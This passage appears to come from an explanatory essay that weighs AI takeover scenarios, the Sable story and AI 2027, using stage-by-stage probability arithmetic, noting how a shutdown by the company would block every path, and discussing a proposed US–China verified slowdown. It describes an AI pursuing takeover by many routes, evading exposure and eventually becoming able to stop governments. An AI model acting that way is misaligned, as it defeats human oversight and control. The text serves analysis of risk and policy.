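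The arithmetic supports this defence up to a point. Suppose a takeover has five stages, and an AI has four independent ways to complete each stage, all with a 50 per cent chance of working. A story that specifies one way to complete each stage has a 3 per cent chance of coming true. But the chance that at least one way works at every stage is 72 per cent, provided that failures do not expose the AI. So a critic who shows that one route is unlikely has not shown that the takeover is unlikely.

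Some details of the Sable story have already turned out to be unnecessary. A video version leaves out the AI's long-term memory and its special ability to use many computers at once. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

The defence is weaker when one event would block every path. If there is an even chance that the company notices the danger and switches the AI off whichever path it takes, the 72 per cent falls to 36 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing than one. But if all hundred assume that AI develops unwanted goals and that nobody stops it in time, they are not independent, because one false assumption would undermine them all. Stories by people who disagree about those assumptions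 would be a better test. *AI 2027* offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

Both groups of authors accept that people could still prevent these endings. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if companies and countries continue to race. In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team published a plan for avoiding the race, which calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Whether the two governments agree to one is a pivotal particular, because every path in both stories depends on it. They can keep trying to agree until an AI is powerful enough to stop them.
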